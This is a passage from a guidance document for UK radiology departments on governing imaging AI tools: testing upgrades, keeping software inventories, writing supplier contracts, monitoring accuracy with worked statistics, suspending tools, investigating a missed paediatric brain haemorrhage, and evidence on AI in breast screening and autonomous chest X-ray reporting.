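Most departments cannot wait for 3,000 X-rays before every upgrade. They can instead keep a permanent set of 60 or more X-rays with confirmed nodules, from all their scanners, and run it through each new version. The manufacturer should not have the set in advance, since it could tune the software to those images. After a scanner update, the department needs to add new images because the old ones no longer look like the scanner's current output.

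A tool with 90% sensitivity will almost certainly miss at least one of 60 random nodules, so the rule is more useful for comparing the new version with the old one. The department tests the new version on 60 nodules that the old version flagged. If the new version misses none, it probably misses fewer than 5% of all the nodules the old version would flag. If it misses one, that limit rises to about 8%.

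Requiring an upgrade to lose no cases would be too strict. In Norway, the better version lost 11 (1.7%) of the 642 cancers that the old one had given the top score. An equally good upgrade would lose at least one case in a test set of 60 about two times in three, and a department that allowed no losses would then reject it. A lost case should lead to a review of the image and a comparison with what the new version gained. The test set therefore also needs nodules that the old version missed, because without them it cannot show any gains.

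### The software inventory

Great Britain already requires a record of which version is in use. *The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) (Amendment) Regulations 2024* added regulation 15(2A) to IR(ME)R from 1 October 2024, listing five details that an employer's inventory must contain for software. These details are a useful minimum, but they would not settle a dispute about an old scan.

| Detail | Required by regulation 15(2A) | Example |
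|---|---|---|
| Software company | Yes | Company name |
| Brand name | Yes | Product name |
| Current version | Yes | 4.3 |
| Year of original installation | Yes | 2024 |
| Year the current version went into clinical use | Yes | 2026 |
| Date and time of the change | No | 12 October 2026, 07:00 |
| Previous versions and their dates | No | 4.2, from 3 March 2025 |
| Threshold | No | 0.42 |
| Scanners covered and their software versions | No | Rooms 1 and 2 |
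| Who approved the change, with the evidence | No | Named clinician; link to the parallel run |

The law requires only the year, so a department that upgraded in February and September 2026 could comply fully and still be unable to show which version analysed an X-ray in June. The last five rows take little effort to add, and a patient's lawyer or the trust's own investigator would ask for the information in them.

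The employer must keep the inventory up to date and show it to the enforcing authority on request. That authority is the Care Quality Commission in England, Healthcare Improvement Scotland or Healthcare Inspectorate Wales. The employer cannot delegate the legal duty, although the named clinician may well maintain the entries.

The duty does not cover MRI and ultrasound tools, or Northern Ireland, which has its own regulations, *The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (Northern Ireland) 2018* (2018). Departments should still keep the same records in both cases.

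The 2024 amendment may also help with AI that the trust does not control. New regulation 6A requires employers involved in the same patient's exposure to cooperate, by exchanging information or otherwise, as far as each needs this to comply. If an outside company reports a trust's CT scans overnight, the trust can reasonably argue that the company should tell it which AI version it uses. The Society of Radiographers' *Updated IR(ME)R guidance published for diagnostic imaging, interventional radiology and nuclear medicine* announces a second edition of the professional guidance that covers software and cooperation between employers, so departments should check their inventory against it.

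### Changes that the regulator has agreed in advance

Device regulators traditionally approve a fixed product, and the manufacturer must return for another review if it makes a significant change. This suits AI badly because manufacturers often improve it by retraining it on more images. A predetermined change control plan lets the regulator review planned changes along with the original product.

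The United States has gone furthest with these plans. Congress gave them a legal basis in 2022, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices there, issued final guidance on their use for AI in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes its planned changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release a change that fits it without a new application.

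For example, a plan for a nodule detector might allow retraining on more adult X-rays as long as sensitivity on a fixed set of test images stays above 90% and specificity above 88%. A retrained version that passed could go straight to hospitals, but a version for children could do so only if the plan covered children.

The UK is at an earlier stage. The MHRA joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing guiding principles for such plans in 2023. The National Commission addressed them in Recommendation 6, which the government has accepted, but acceptance does not itself create a legal route. For now, UK departments will mostly see these plans in the documents of products also sold in the US. An FDA authorisation does not by itself permit a change in the UK.

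These plans benefit patients. In the Norwegian study, the new version gave the top score to 47 more of the cancers found at screening than the old one did. If a regulator took an extra year to approve such an upgrade, hospitals would use the weaker version for that year.

But a plan covers only whether the manufacturer may release the change. The manufacturer tests the change on its own images, and the Aberdeen results show how badly a threshold chosen elsewhere can fit local machines. If the plans work as intended, upgrades will arrive more often, so hospitals will have more local checks to make. The named clinician should ask whether a product has such a plan, what it allows and how the manufacturer will report each change made under it. The regulator's prior agreement to a change may justify a shorter parallel run, but the hospital should still check the threshold.

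### When the platform upgrades itself

Many departments get their AI through a hosted platform, so the supplier can replace a tool overnight without hospital staff doing anything.

The Royal College of Radiologists' 2026 consultation draft on workflows says that platform companies can be responsible for timely upgrades. It leaves medicolegal responsibility for interpreting images with radiologists, and warns that a new version of an algorithm can perform differently. It does not make anyone at the hospital responsible for approving upgrades. The supplier can therefore install a version that neither the reporters nor the trust chose, and they must still answer for its results.

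Suppliers have good reasons to want every hospital on the same version. Old versions may have security holes or known faults, and each extra version is another product to maintain and monitor. If fifty trusts could each refuse an upgrade, the supplier might have to keep several versions running indefinitely, and the trusts would pay for it. A manufacturer that discovers a dangerous fault must also be able to withdraw the old version at once.

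Trusts have an equally good case, because the supplier does not know their patients, scanners or worklists, and a court examining a missed cancer will ask what the trust did to check the tool. UK device law and professional guidance do not settle whose view prevails, so trusts have to do so by contract.

A workable compromise is that the trust can always refuse a new version, because the PACS manager can stop sending images to it, but cannot expect the supplier to run the old version for ever. If the supplier withdraws the old version before the department has finished its checks, reporters work without the tool for a few days or weeks. This is inconvenient, but safer than running an unchecked version.

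Trusts also need a way to discover unannounced upgrades. Every AI result should carry the software's version number, and the PACS or RIS can alert the named clinician when the number changes. As a second safeguard, the trust can send the same 20 anonymised test images to the platform every week. An unchanged detection tool should normally return the same results each time, so any difference means that the software, the threshold or the platform has changed. This test works less well for drafting tools, which may word the same report differently on different days, and it cannot detect a change to the scanner.

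### The veto and the contract

The named clinician should be able to veto any software change that could alter a result, because the decision may depend on a clinical review of disputed images. The supplier should never be able to treat the lack of a reply as approval. If the clinician is on leave and the deputy has not replied, the old version should stay in use or the tool should be switched off.

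With no time limit on the veto, a busy clinician could leave a better version waiting for months. The clinician should therefore decide within the notice period or give a written reason for needing longer. An urgent fix for a dangerous fault cannot wait 30 days. The clinician can either switch the tool off until the department has checked the fix, or accept the fix after a few test examinations and complete the parallel run later. Switching the tool off is usually better, unless the department can no longer manage safely without it.

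The Royal College of Radiologists suggests asking suppliers how they manage and communicate updates, whether they test performance again after updates or when new scanners arrive, and whether they support hospitals that want to do their own testing. A supplier can answer all of these questions well and still change its practice the following year, so the contract needs specific terms on upgrades:

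- The supplier gives 30 days' written notice of any change that could alter results, including a change of threshold, and releases it to the trust only after written approval.
- It provides the new version for testing on the trust's own scans, at no extra charge, while the old version stays in use.
- It keeps the old version available for at least 90 days after the upgrade, unless that version is unsafe, and can restore it within a stated number of hours.
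- It may install urgent security patches without approval only if they leave the AI and its threshold unchanged, and it reports them the same day.
- Every result carries the version number and threshold.
- It keeps each retired version, or a means of running it, for as long as a patient could bring a claim.
- The trust pays nothing for any period in which it has refused an upgrade and the supplier cannot provide the old version.
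- A platform supplier obtains matching commitments from the manufacturer of every tool it hosts.

Suppliers will probably resist keeping retired versions, because claims about children can be made two decades later. A trust that cannot get this term should at least save the AI's original output with each examination, so that an expert can see what the reporter saw even if nobody can run the software again. A small trust that lacks the bargaining power to get the 90-day term should negotiate through its imaging network. The notice period and the right to refuse matter most, and a trust that cannot get those should buy a different product.

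## Monitoring the tool, stopping it and investigating harm

A version that passes every check on the day of an upgrade can still perform badly six months later. A new clinic may send the department older and sicker patients, or staff may start relying on the results in ways nobody planned. The Royal College of Radiologists groups what to monitor under "people", "process" and "product", and the named clinician needs at least one regular check for each.

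### People, process and product

"People" covers whether everyone who sees the AI results uses them as intended. Logs can show part of this, such as how often reporters save a first reading before they reveal the AI's marks, but they don't record what people assume. In the College's case of a child with a brain haemorrhage, the radiographer saw the bleed but assumed the AI would flag it. To find such assumptions, the named clinician could ask a few radiographers and emergency doctors each month what they would do if they saw something serious and the AI did not flag it.

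"Process" means whether the tool analyses every eligible scan and returns the result in time to be useful. Suppose the RIS lists 2,000 adult chest X-rays in a month and the platform returns 1,940 results. If the 60 missing results are scattered across the hospital, the cause is probably an occasional network fault. If they all come from one portable machine in intensive care, the tool has not been working there at all. The department should also count any results returned for patients the tool does not cover, such as children.

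"Product" means whether the AI's findings are right, which takes the most work to establish. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed ten radiologists in Europe and six in the United States. They most often compared AI results with the signed reports by hand. The radiologists lacked time for this and struggled to get colleagues to record errors, and some vendors could not explain how to monitor their own products. Most of their AI projects had not reached full clinical use by the 2024 interviews, so practice may have improved since. In an earlier survey that Chow and colleagues cite, 58% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis.

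*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* proposes automating monitoring with additional models that indicate, for each scan, how far a doctor can trust the AI's brain haemorrhage result. This could spare radiologists some checking, but models trained on similar images may make the same mistakes.

### Four measures of whether the findings are right

The College's sample audit concerns pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall that can collapse the lung. Four measures are particularly useful:

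- The disagreement rate is the share of examinations in which the AI's result and the signed report differ.
- Sensitivity is the share of real pneumothoraces that the AI flags.
- Positive predictive value is the share of the AI's flags that are right.
- The enhanced detection rate is the number of real pneumothoraces that the AI found and the report missed, divided by all confirmed pneumothoraces.

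Suppose the tool runs in shadow mode on 2,000 chest X-rays and flags 60 for pneumothorax. The signed reports mention 36 pneumothoraces, of which the AI flagged 30. That leaves 30 flags without a matching report and six reported pneumothoraces without a flag. An experienced radiologist reviews all 36 disagreements and finds that four of the unmatched flags were real pneumothoraces and that the six reports were correct. Months later, CT scans reveal five more pneumothoraces that both the AI and the reporters had missed.

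| Measure | Taking the report as correct | After expert review | After the later CT scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | 36 of 2,000 (1.8%) | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Sensitivity | 30 of 36 (83%) | 34 of 40 (85%) | 34 of 45 (76%) |
| Positive predictive value | 30 of 60 (50%) | 34 of 60 (57%) | 34 of 60 (57%) |
| Enhanced detection rate | Cannot be calculated | 4 of 40 (10%) | 4 of 45 (9%) |

The disagreement rate takes little work to measure because it needs no independent reference standard, but it does not show whether the AI or the reporter was wrong. The other three measures need a reference standard. Positive predictive value is the easiest, because somebody only has to review the 60 flagged X-rays. Sensitivity is the hardest, because somebody has to find the missed cases among the 1,934 X-rays that the AI and the reporter both passed. The College would ideally use pathology or the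 patient's final outcome as the standard, but accepts follow-up imaging or the radiologist's report. A department that uses only the report should call the result "agreement with reports", not "sensitivity".

Once the tool goes live, the final report is no longer independent of the AI, because the reporter has seen the AI result before signing. If tired reporters begin to accept whatever the AI marks, the disagreement rate falls, which looks like an improvement. The department should therefore compare the AI with the reporter's saved first reading as well as with the final report. Measuring the enhanced detection rate in live use also requires those first readings, because they show what the reporter would have missed without the AI.

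The College's audit also checks whether emergency doctors had noted the pneumothorax before the report arrived. A tool that barely improves radiologists' accuracy might still help a junior doctor at night.

### When a rise from 3% to 8% is more than chance

In an example from the Royal College of Radiologists, the disagreement rate for pneumothorax rises from 3% to 8% between two audits, which could prompt a review of the affected cases and closer monitoring. The example gives no sample sizes, and the strength of the evidence depends on them.

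With 100 scans in each audit, the disagreements rise from three to eight. A standard test divides the difference between the two rates by the amount it would typically vary by chance. The average of the two rates is 5.5%, so the calculation is:

0.05 ÷ √(0.055 × 0.945 × 2/100) = 1.55

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.12, meaning that if the true rate had not changed, about 12% of such pairs of audits would show a difference at least this large in either direction. With 200 scans in each audit and a rise from six disagreements to 16, the result is 2.19 and the p-value is about 0.03. Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious with small counts, gives p-values of about 0.21 and 0.05 respectively.

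A p-value of 0.12 does not show that the tool is fine, because with 100 scans per audit the data are compatible with anything from a fall of one percentage point in the disagreement rate to a rise of 11. The clinician should look at the eight disagreements, which takes less than half an hour at three minutes each. If five of them are missed pneumothoraces on X-rays from the same portable machine, the problem fairly clearly involves that machine, whatever the p-value.

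Larger samples help, and a department can use its whole caseload if its reporters record each disagreement with one click. In 2,000 X-rays a month, the same rise would take the number of disagreements from 60 to 160, a change far too large to be chance.

Comparing each month only with the one before also ignores the earlier data. Chow and colleagues describe a proposal to use statistical process control, a method from manufacturing in which staff set limits around a normal range and investigate any result outside them. The table shows limits for a tool with a stable disagreement rate of 3%, set at two and three standard errors above that rate.

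| Scans checked each month | Look closer above | Consider suspension above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4% | 8.1% |
| 200 | 5.4% | 6.6% |
| 500 | 4.5% | 5.3% |
| 2,000 | 3.8% | 4.1% |

A department with five tools makes 60 of these monthly checks a year. Even if nothing is wrong, the department can expect one or two results above the lower limit each year and roughly one above the higher limit each decade. Tracking several measures for each tool would produce more false alarms.

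With 2,000 scans, a rise from 3% to 4.2% passes the higher limit even if all the extra disagreements are marks on nipple shadows that reporters dismiss in seconds. The MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026), on the second phase of its AI Airlock testing programme, reports a consistent finding that statistical significance does not always equate to clinical importance. The clinician should therefore review the cases when a limit is passed and base the next step on what they show.

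### When to sample more, suspend and restart

The figures in the triggers below are proposed starting points for the governance meeting that sets a department's limits. A tool that looks for brain bleeds should have stricter limits than one that measures bone age.

| Signal | Sample more closely | Suspend | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | Above the lower limit in any month | Above the higher limit, and review shows the AI is usually wrong | The cause is known and a fresh sample is within limits |
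| Missed findings | One serious miss that looks obvious on the image | Two such misses in a month, or one that suggests a fault | The corrected tool finds the missed cases and others like them |
| Eligible scans without a result | More than 1% in a week | Scans fail to reach the reporting queue and nobody knows why | Test scans and a day's live scans all arrive |
| Patients outside the intended purpose | One such result | The department cannot filter these patients out the same day | Test scans show that the filter works |
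| Software version | The supplier gives late notice of a change | The version changes without approval | The department has completed its upgrade checks |
| Manufacturer's safety notice | It concerns a function the department does not use | It concerns a function the department uses | The remedy is in place and tested |

One missed finding is not normally enough to suspend a tool, because a tool with 90% sensitivity misses about one in ten positive cases even when it is working as intended. Missing a large, obvious bleed can be enough, because it may mean the software is reading the wrong images or has stopped working properly.

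The clinician can suspend only part of the tool's use, for example by stopping it on one scanner, or by turning off the triage and keeping the marks on the image. For the first month after a restart, the department should double its usual sample.

#### Stopping a tool at two in the morning

Out of hours, the duty radiologist has the power to suspend a tool. Some trusts send their night-time scans to an outside company, so there may be no duty radiologist in the building. The trust should then give the power to its on-call consultant radiologist and, if nobody can reach the consultant, to the senior radiographer on shift. The outside company's radiologists need a number to ring if they notice a fault. None of these people should be able to restart the tool.

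To stop a detection aid, it may be enough for the on-call PACS or IT engineer to hide its marks. Stopping a triage tool takes more work because the worklist stays in the order the AI gave it. Someone has to re-sort the list by clinical urgency and waiting time, and a radiologist should then look at the unflagged scans that have waited longest. Emergency department staff also have to know that the tool is off, because a doctor who expects an alert for every bleed will otherwise assume that no alert means no bleed.

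The named clinician reviews the suspension the next day. If it proves unnecessary, nobody should criticise the person who ordered it in good faith, because criticism will make others hesitate to suspend the tool.

### What the manufacturer must monitor by law

*The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* set the current rules on manufacturers' post-market surveillance in Great Britain. According to the MHRA, they became law on 16 December 2024 and took effect on 16 June 2025. The standards body BSI gives the same June date in *Great Britain's Updated Post-Market Surveillance Requirements Now in Force*. The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance wrongly gives the start date as 1 October 2024, possibly because the College confused the regulations with the IR(ME)R amendments, which took effect that day.

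The correct date matters because the new rules cover only devices that manufacturers placed on the market or put into service from then on. The previous surveillance rules still apply to older devices. Two hospitals could therefore have the same product under different rules if one installed it in 2024 and the other in 2026. It is not obvious whether a major upgrade brings an old installation under the new rules, so a department should ask the supplier in writing which rules it follows.

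Under the new rules, the manufacturer must have a surveillance plan with indicators, threshold values and a statistical method for detecting a significant increase in incidents. It must investigate complaints, correct faults and report worrying trends to the regulator. If it takes corrective action to prevent serious incidents, it must take all reasonable steps to send users a field safety notice, which explains the risk and what they should do. The department should give the supplier an address that both the named clinician and the deputy check.

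The manufacturer must also summarise its findings at least every year for higher-risk devices, every two years for class IIa and every three years for class I, the lowest risk class. According to HTN, the National Commission found that manufacturers themselves declare many AI products to be class I. A hospital that takes 2,000 X-rays a month could run 72,000 examinations through a class I tool between two of these summaries.

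No equivalent regulations set out how a hospital must monitor imaging AI. The hospital's responsibility to monitor it comes from clinical governance, the College's guidance and, in England, DCB0160. The manufacturer can compare many hospitals but usually cannot see signed reports, later diagnoses or how staff behave, which a hospital can see only for its own patients. The regulator can require the manufacturer to provide its surveillance plan within three working days. A hospital has no such right under the regulations, so the College suggests asking the supplier for a copy or a summary.

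### A child with a brain haemorrhage

In the College's hypothetical case, a child's haemorrhage went unreported for several hours because the triage tool covered only adults. The department reported the event internally and discussed it at governance meetings. A real case would also need reports to the MHRA and the manufacturer and a conversation with the family, none of which the College's account includes.

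Suppose the scan took place at 19:00 on Monday 2 November 2026 and the radiologist opened it at 23:30. The radiologist first calls the doctor treating the child, then searches the list for other children's head CTs and reads them. The tool can stay on for adults only if staff can separate the children's scans that night, for example by moving them all to the top of the list. If they can't, the radiologist suspends the tool.

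#### Securing the evidence

On Tuesday morning the PACS manager saves the version number, the threshold, the routing rules, the platform's logs and the worklist history. The trust also asks the supplier in writing to preserve its own logs, because some systems delete them after a few weeks.

Investigators need to establish from the logs whether the tool skipped the child's scan or analysed it and found nothing. If it skipped the scan, the software worked as the manufacturer intended, and the fault lies in the worklist, which didn't show staff that the AI had not analysed the scan. If it analysed the scan, the trust was using the tool outside its intended purpose, and other children may also have had false negative results.

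The trust should copy the evidence before the supplier installs a fix, even if the supplier wants to install it at once. The surveillance regulations also require a manufacturer to inform the regulator before any investigation that alters the device in a way that could affect later analysis of the incident's cause.

#### The local report and the investigation

The radiologist or radiographer reports the incident on the hospital's system, such as Datix. In England, the trust then decides how to investigate under the NHS's Patient Safety Incident Response Framework. The named clinician should give evidence but not lead the investigation, because they approved the tool and may have failed to consider how it would affect children.

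The investigators should also check whether other children were harmed. The RIS can list every child's head CT since the tool went live, with scan and report times. If six of 90 scans showed something urgent, someone has to find out whether delay harmed any of those children.

#### The Yellow Card and the manufacturer

The trust should report to the MHRA as soon as possible. The MHRA describes reporting as essential but not legally required for organisations that use a device. The legal duty falls on the manufacturer. A trust in England or Wales uses the Yellow Card site, while one in Scotland reports to Health Facilities Scotland. Northern Ireland follows EU device law, and the MHRA asks trusts there to contact it. This guidance dates from January 2023, so a department should check that these routes are still current before it needs them.

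The guidance sets three criteria: an event happened, the device may have contributed, and the event led or might have led to death or a serious deterioration in health. A near miss counts if a repeat could cause such harm. The child's case clearly meets the first and third. The MHRA's *Guidance for manufacturers on reporting adverse incidents involving software* includes among its examples a missed or incorrect diagnosis after someone used a triage tool "off-label (against disclaimer)", so the case may also meet the second, even if a supplier argues that the tool was never meant for children. After such misuse, the manufacturer must consider whether a better design or clearer instructions would prevent the same mistake elsewhere.

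The College advises hospitals to report independently of the vendor. The trust should also tell the manufacturer directly, in writing, because the manufacturer's deadlines run from when it becomes aware of the incident. Under *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024*, a manufacturer has at most 15 days to report a serious incident. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health, and 2 days for a serious public health threat. If the trust writes on 3 November, the manufacturer must report by 13 November if the delay has left the child seriously worse, or by 18 November if it only might have done so.

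If the regulator has notified the manufacturer of the incident and the manufacturer decides it was not serious, the manufacturer must explain why. If the regulator disagrees, the manufacturer must treat the incident as serious. The trust therefore has good reason to send its own report and evidence instead of relying on the supplier's account.

#### The learning meeting

Radiology departments discuss errors at a radiology events and learning meeting (REALM). Radiologists would learn little by discussing this case on their own, because the failure involved the emergency department, the radiographers and the people who set up the worklist. Staff from all these groups should attend the meeting.

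To prevent a repeat, the College suggests a second safeguard. Radiographers could tell a radiologist directly about critical findings, or check that the AI has moved the scan up the list. Telling a radiologist directly is better because it works even when the AI is wrong, switched off or unsuitable for the patient. The department should then use the College's AI registry to find other trusts that use the product, and share the case with them.

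#### Telling the family

In England, the statutory duty of candour falls on the trust. It applies when an unintended or unexpected incident in a patient's care appears to have caused, or could still cause, death, severe or moderate harm, or prolonged psychological harm. The duty applies if the delay meant the child needed an operation that earlier treatment could have avoided.

The trust must tell the parents in person as soon as reasonably practicable, and give them a true account of what it knows so far. It must apologise, explain what it will investigate and follow up in writing. It should not wait for the manufacturer's findings. An apology is not in itself an admission of negligence, which a court would judge separately.

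If the delay made no difference to the child, the statutory duty may not apply, but doctors and radiographers still have a professional duty to be open when something goes wrong. Scotland and Wales have their own statutory duties of candour for healthcare organisations. Northern Ireland had not passed an equivalent by 2025, so a trust there should check whether that has changed.

The explanation should specify that the hospital used software to decide which scans to read first, that the software was not designed for children, and that the hospital had not made other arrangements for them. Saying "the computer missed it" would be misleading if the tool never analysed the scan.

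### Why so few incidents are on record

There seems to be no well-documented UK case from 2025 or 2026 in which an official investigation found that imaging AI had harmed a patient. When HSSIB responded to the National Commission in September 2026, it had recently launched an investigation into ambient voice technology, which turns conversations with patients into notes.

This is weak evidence that imaging AI is safe. Pulse reported that the MHRA had searched its Yellow Card database for incidents related to AI scribes and found none. The software may have caused no harm, or nobody may have thought to report it, since many clinicians do not know that the scheme covers AI. Harm from imaging AI is also easy to file under another heading. A hospital might record the child's case as a delayed report without mentioning the software that sorted the list.

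The named clinician can add a question to the local incident form: "Did AI analyse, prioritise or fail to process this examination?" The department can then count these cases itself, including those in which the AI turns out to have been irrelevant to the incident.

People also stop reporting if they never hear what happened. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare discussed giving professionals and providers better feedback on the incidents they report (*National AI Commission 3rd meeting public minutes*). HTN reports that the Commission's final recommendations include an improved Yellow Card scheme and fines for manufacturers that break the law. A department can give feedback without waiting for these changes. A radiographer who reports that the AI skipped a scan should hear within a week or so what the department found and whether it has changed anything.

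## When no clinician checks every result

A reporter can accept or override a result only if they have the image and the AI's output before anything happens to the patient. In some uses of imaging AI, no reporter has both in time. A triage tool can leave a scan near the bottom of a list before anyone has opened it. Emergency staff may send a patient home on an AI result hours before the radiology report. In breast screening, software can replace one of the two people who read each mammogram. Some software can report normal chest X-rays without a reader, although UK rules do not currently allow this.

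The named clinician cannot rely on reporters to catch each error in these uses. The clinician can still decide in advance how the tool will run, which patients it will cover, which results people will check and what will make the department stop using it.

| Use | Who acts on the AI result | What a missed disease looks like | What the named clinician owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Whoever takes the next scan from the list | A cancer or bleed that waits unread | The threshold, eligible patients and the longest wait for an unflagged scan |
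| Emergency care before the report | An emergency doctor or nurse practitioner | A patient sent home with a fracture | Which staff and patients, and a daily comparison with the reports |
| One of two breast screening readers | The remaining reader, and an arbitrator if they disagree | A cancer that appears before the next screening | The local threshold, the review of those cancers and a reserve of human readers |
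| Normal chest X-rays reported alone | Nobody in radiology; the GP receives the report | A cancer reported as normal and found months later | In a trial, the threshold, eligible patients, sample checks and stop rule |

### Triage and the emergency department

Suppose 1,000 GP chest X-rays wait an average of ten days for a report. The tool in the earlier worked example flags 116 of them, including 18 of the 20 that show the finding. If reporters read the flagged X-rays after one day, the other 884 wait 11.2 days on average, because the tool changes the order of the work without reducing it. The 18 flagged patients who have the finding get their reports nine days sooner, and the two it missed wait about a day longer.

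That is a good exchange while the unflagged queue stays short. But a manager who sees urgent cases reported within a day might move reporters elsewhere. The unflagged wait could then grow to a month, with the two missed patients still in the queue. The named clinician should set a maximum wait, after which an unflagged scan goes to the top of the list whatever the AI found. If scans keep reaching that limit, the department should turn the sorting off.

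Triage is the easiest of these uses to check, because somebody eventually reads every scan. The RIS can list each X-ray that the tool did not flag but the reporter called abnormal, and how long it waited to be read. The Royal College of Radiologists' *IR(ME)R* (2026) also includes prioritisation among the parts of clinical evaluation that AI may assist, which strengthens the case for adding triage tools to the software inventory.

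In the emergency department someone does look at the image, but they may have little training in reading it. The Royal College of Radiologists counts any assessment of an image that affects a patient's management as a clinical evaluation, wherever it takes place. The person making it must be trained and must be entitled as an operator, meaning authorised under the employer's procedures. In the College's example, emergency doctors and advanced nurse practitioners use AI that highlights possible fractures. They are trained in both X-rays and the tool, look at every image in the study, and record their evaluation in the patient's notes.

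A locum who sees no AI mark on a wrist X-ray and discharges the patient on that basis has not done this. The named clinician and the head of the emergency department need a list of who is entitled, and the PACS should ideally hide AI results from everyone else.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, gave conditional support to four fracture-detection products for urgent care in January 2025, while their makers collect more evidence. The tools help the person treating the patient, and the later radiology report remains the safeguard. That safeguard works only if the report arrives quickly and somebody compares it with the emergency notes. Many departments already make this comparison and could add the AI result to it. If more patients need calling back than before the tool was introduced, the named clinician should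 withdraw it from emergency staff.

Hospitals have made this mistake without software. In 2017 the Care Quality Commission found that a Portsmouth hospital had left junior doctors to interpret more than 20,000 chest X-rays without adequate training. Three patients with lung cancer had suffered serious harm. In the same situation, an AI result showing no abnormality could make untrained staff more confident.

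### AI as one of two breast screening readers

In UK breast screening, two people normally read each mammogram, and a third reader or a group settles disagreements. If AI replaces one of the two readers, and both the AI and the remaining reader clear a woman's mammogram, she is not due back for three years. A cancer they missed may then be diagnosed between screening rounds, as an interval cancer.

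The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised more than 105,000 women. In the intervention group, AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, so a person still looked at every mammogram. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
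| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported the screening results, with 44% fewer readings in the AI group. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported that the rate of interval cancers in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the comparison group. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, and its upper end was just below the limit of 1.2 that the researchers had set in advance. AI-supported reading therefore did not leave substantially more cancers to emerge between screenings, but the trial did not prove that it left fewer. Swedish women return for screening after about two years or less, so a missed cancer has less time to grow than it would in the UK.

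MASAI tested AI that decides how many people read a mammogram. Dembrower and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing AI as a direct replacement for one of two radiologists, with 55,581 women in Stockholm. Two radiologists and an AI read every examination. One radiologist plus the AI found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250. Because the second radiologist still read every examination, the study could not show how the first would have behaved when working alone with the AI.

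NHS Grampian's evaluation, GEMINI, involved 10,889 women. Two people read each mammogram as usual, and staff rechecked some cases that the AI had flagged but the readers had passed. These rechecks found 11 extra cancers, about one per 1,000 women. Estimates that the AI could cut reading work by around 30% come from simulating other arrangements on the same data, so GEMINI supports AI as an extra check more strongly than as a substitute for a reader.

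The UK's EDITH trial should test substitution on a much larger scale. The government announced it in February 2025 with £11 million of funding and a plan to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites. One aim is to find out whether a single reader with AI can safely do the work of two. Women are screened every three years, so the figures on interval cancers cannot be complete until at least three years after the last woman's mammogram.

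The UK National Screening Committee advises ministers on screening in all four nations. It declined to recommend AI for the breast screening programme after a review by Freeman and colleagues (2021). In that review, 34 of 36 AI systems were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all were less accurate than two radiologists working together. The Swedish trials have since superseded much of that evidence, but a local service should still not drop its second reader on its own authority. It should check the Committee's current position before planning any change.

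If the programme does adopt AI readers, the named clinician would set the local threshold. The Aberdeen researchers discovered how difficult this is when a machine update tripled their AI's recall rate. Stopping the AI would also be harder than elsewhere, because a service that screens 30,000 women a year would suddenly need 2,500 extra human readings a month. The service must therefore keep human readers in reserve.

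### Software that reports normal chest X-rays

Software for autonomous normal reporting issues reports on chest X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence and sends the rest to a human reporter. Oxipit's *UKIO 2025 reflections* (2025) describes the company's product as the only one CE-certified for this use.

Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested such a tool on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It passed 130 as normal, but ten of these were abnormal, including one with a critical finding. The tool caught 616 of the 617 critical X-rays (99.8%), whereas the radiologists had caught about 93.5% in their original reports.

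The 99.8% figure makes the tool sound safer than it would be for the patients it handles alone. The tool missed one critical finding among the 130 X-rays it ruled out, a rate of nearly eight per 1,000, although a single case makes that estimate very uncertain. Nearly three-quarters of the patients had abnormal X-rays, so a tool used on healthier GP patients should miss fewer. A department should still ask suppliers for the miss rate among ruled-out X-rays as well as the sensitivity.

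A second Danish study, by Plesner and colleagues (2024), illustrates the choice of a threshold. Of its 1,961 X-rays, 730 were unremarkable and 1,231 were not. The last two columns below are calculated from the study's figures.

| Sensitivity | Unremarkable X-rays ruled out | Other X-rays wrongly ruled out | Share of all X-rays ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | About 1 | 9% |
| 99.0% | 344 | About 12 | 18% |
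| 98.0% | 385 | About 25 | 21% |

Lowering the software's sensitivity from 99.0% to 98.0% saves a radiologist from reading 41 unremarkable X-rays but misses about 13 more abnormal ones. Many of the missed abnormalities will be minor, but it still looks like a poor trade. When Plesner and colleagues set the software to the same sensitivity as the original reports, it missed 27 critical findings, while the reports missed 14. Two readers with the same sensitivity can therefore do different amounts of harm, so whoever sets the threshold has to check which diseases the tool misses.

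Both studies were retrospective, so neither shows what happens to patients when nobody reads the X-ray. In its 2023 guidance on chest X-ray AI for suspected lung cancer in GP patients, NICE asked for more research. It allowed centres that already had the software to keep using it only if an evaluation was in place and a clinician reviewed the images. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence-derived software to analyse chest X-rays* lists practical obstacles to that research, including a lack of staff to collect data. A trust should check whether NICE has since updated its advice.

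### Whether IR(ME)R allows a report without a human

Regulation 12(9) of *The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* requires employers to ensure that "a clinical evaluation of the outcome of each exposure" is "recorded in accordance with the employer's procedures", except when the person was exposed while comforting a patient.

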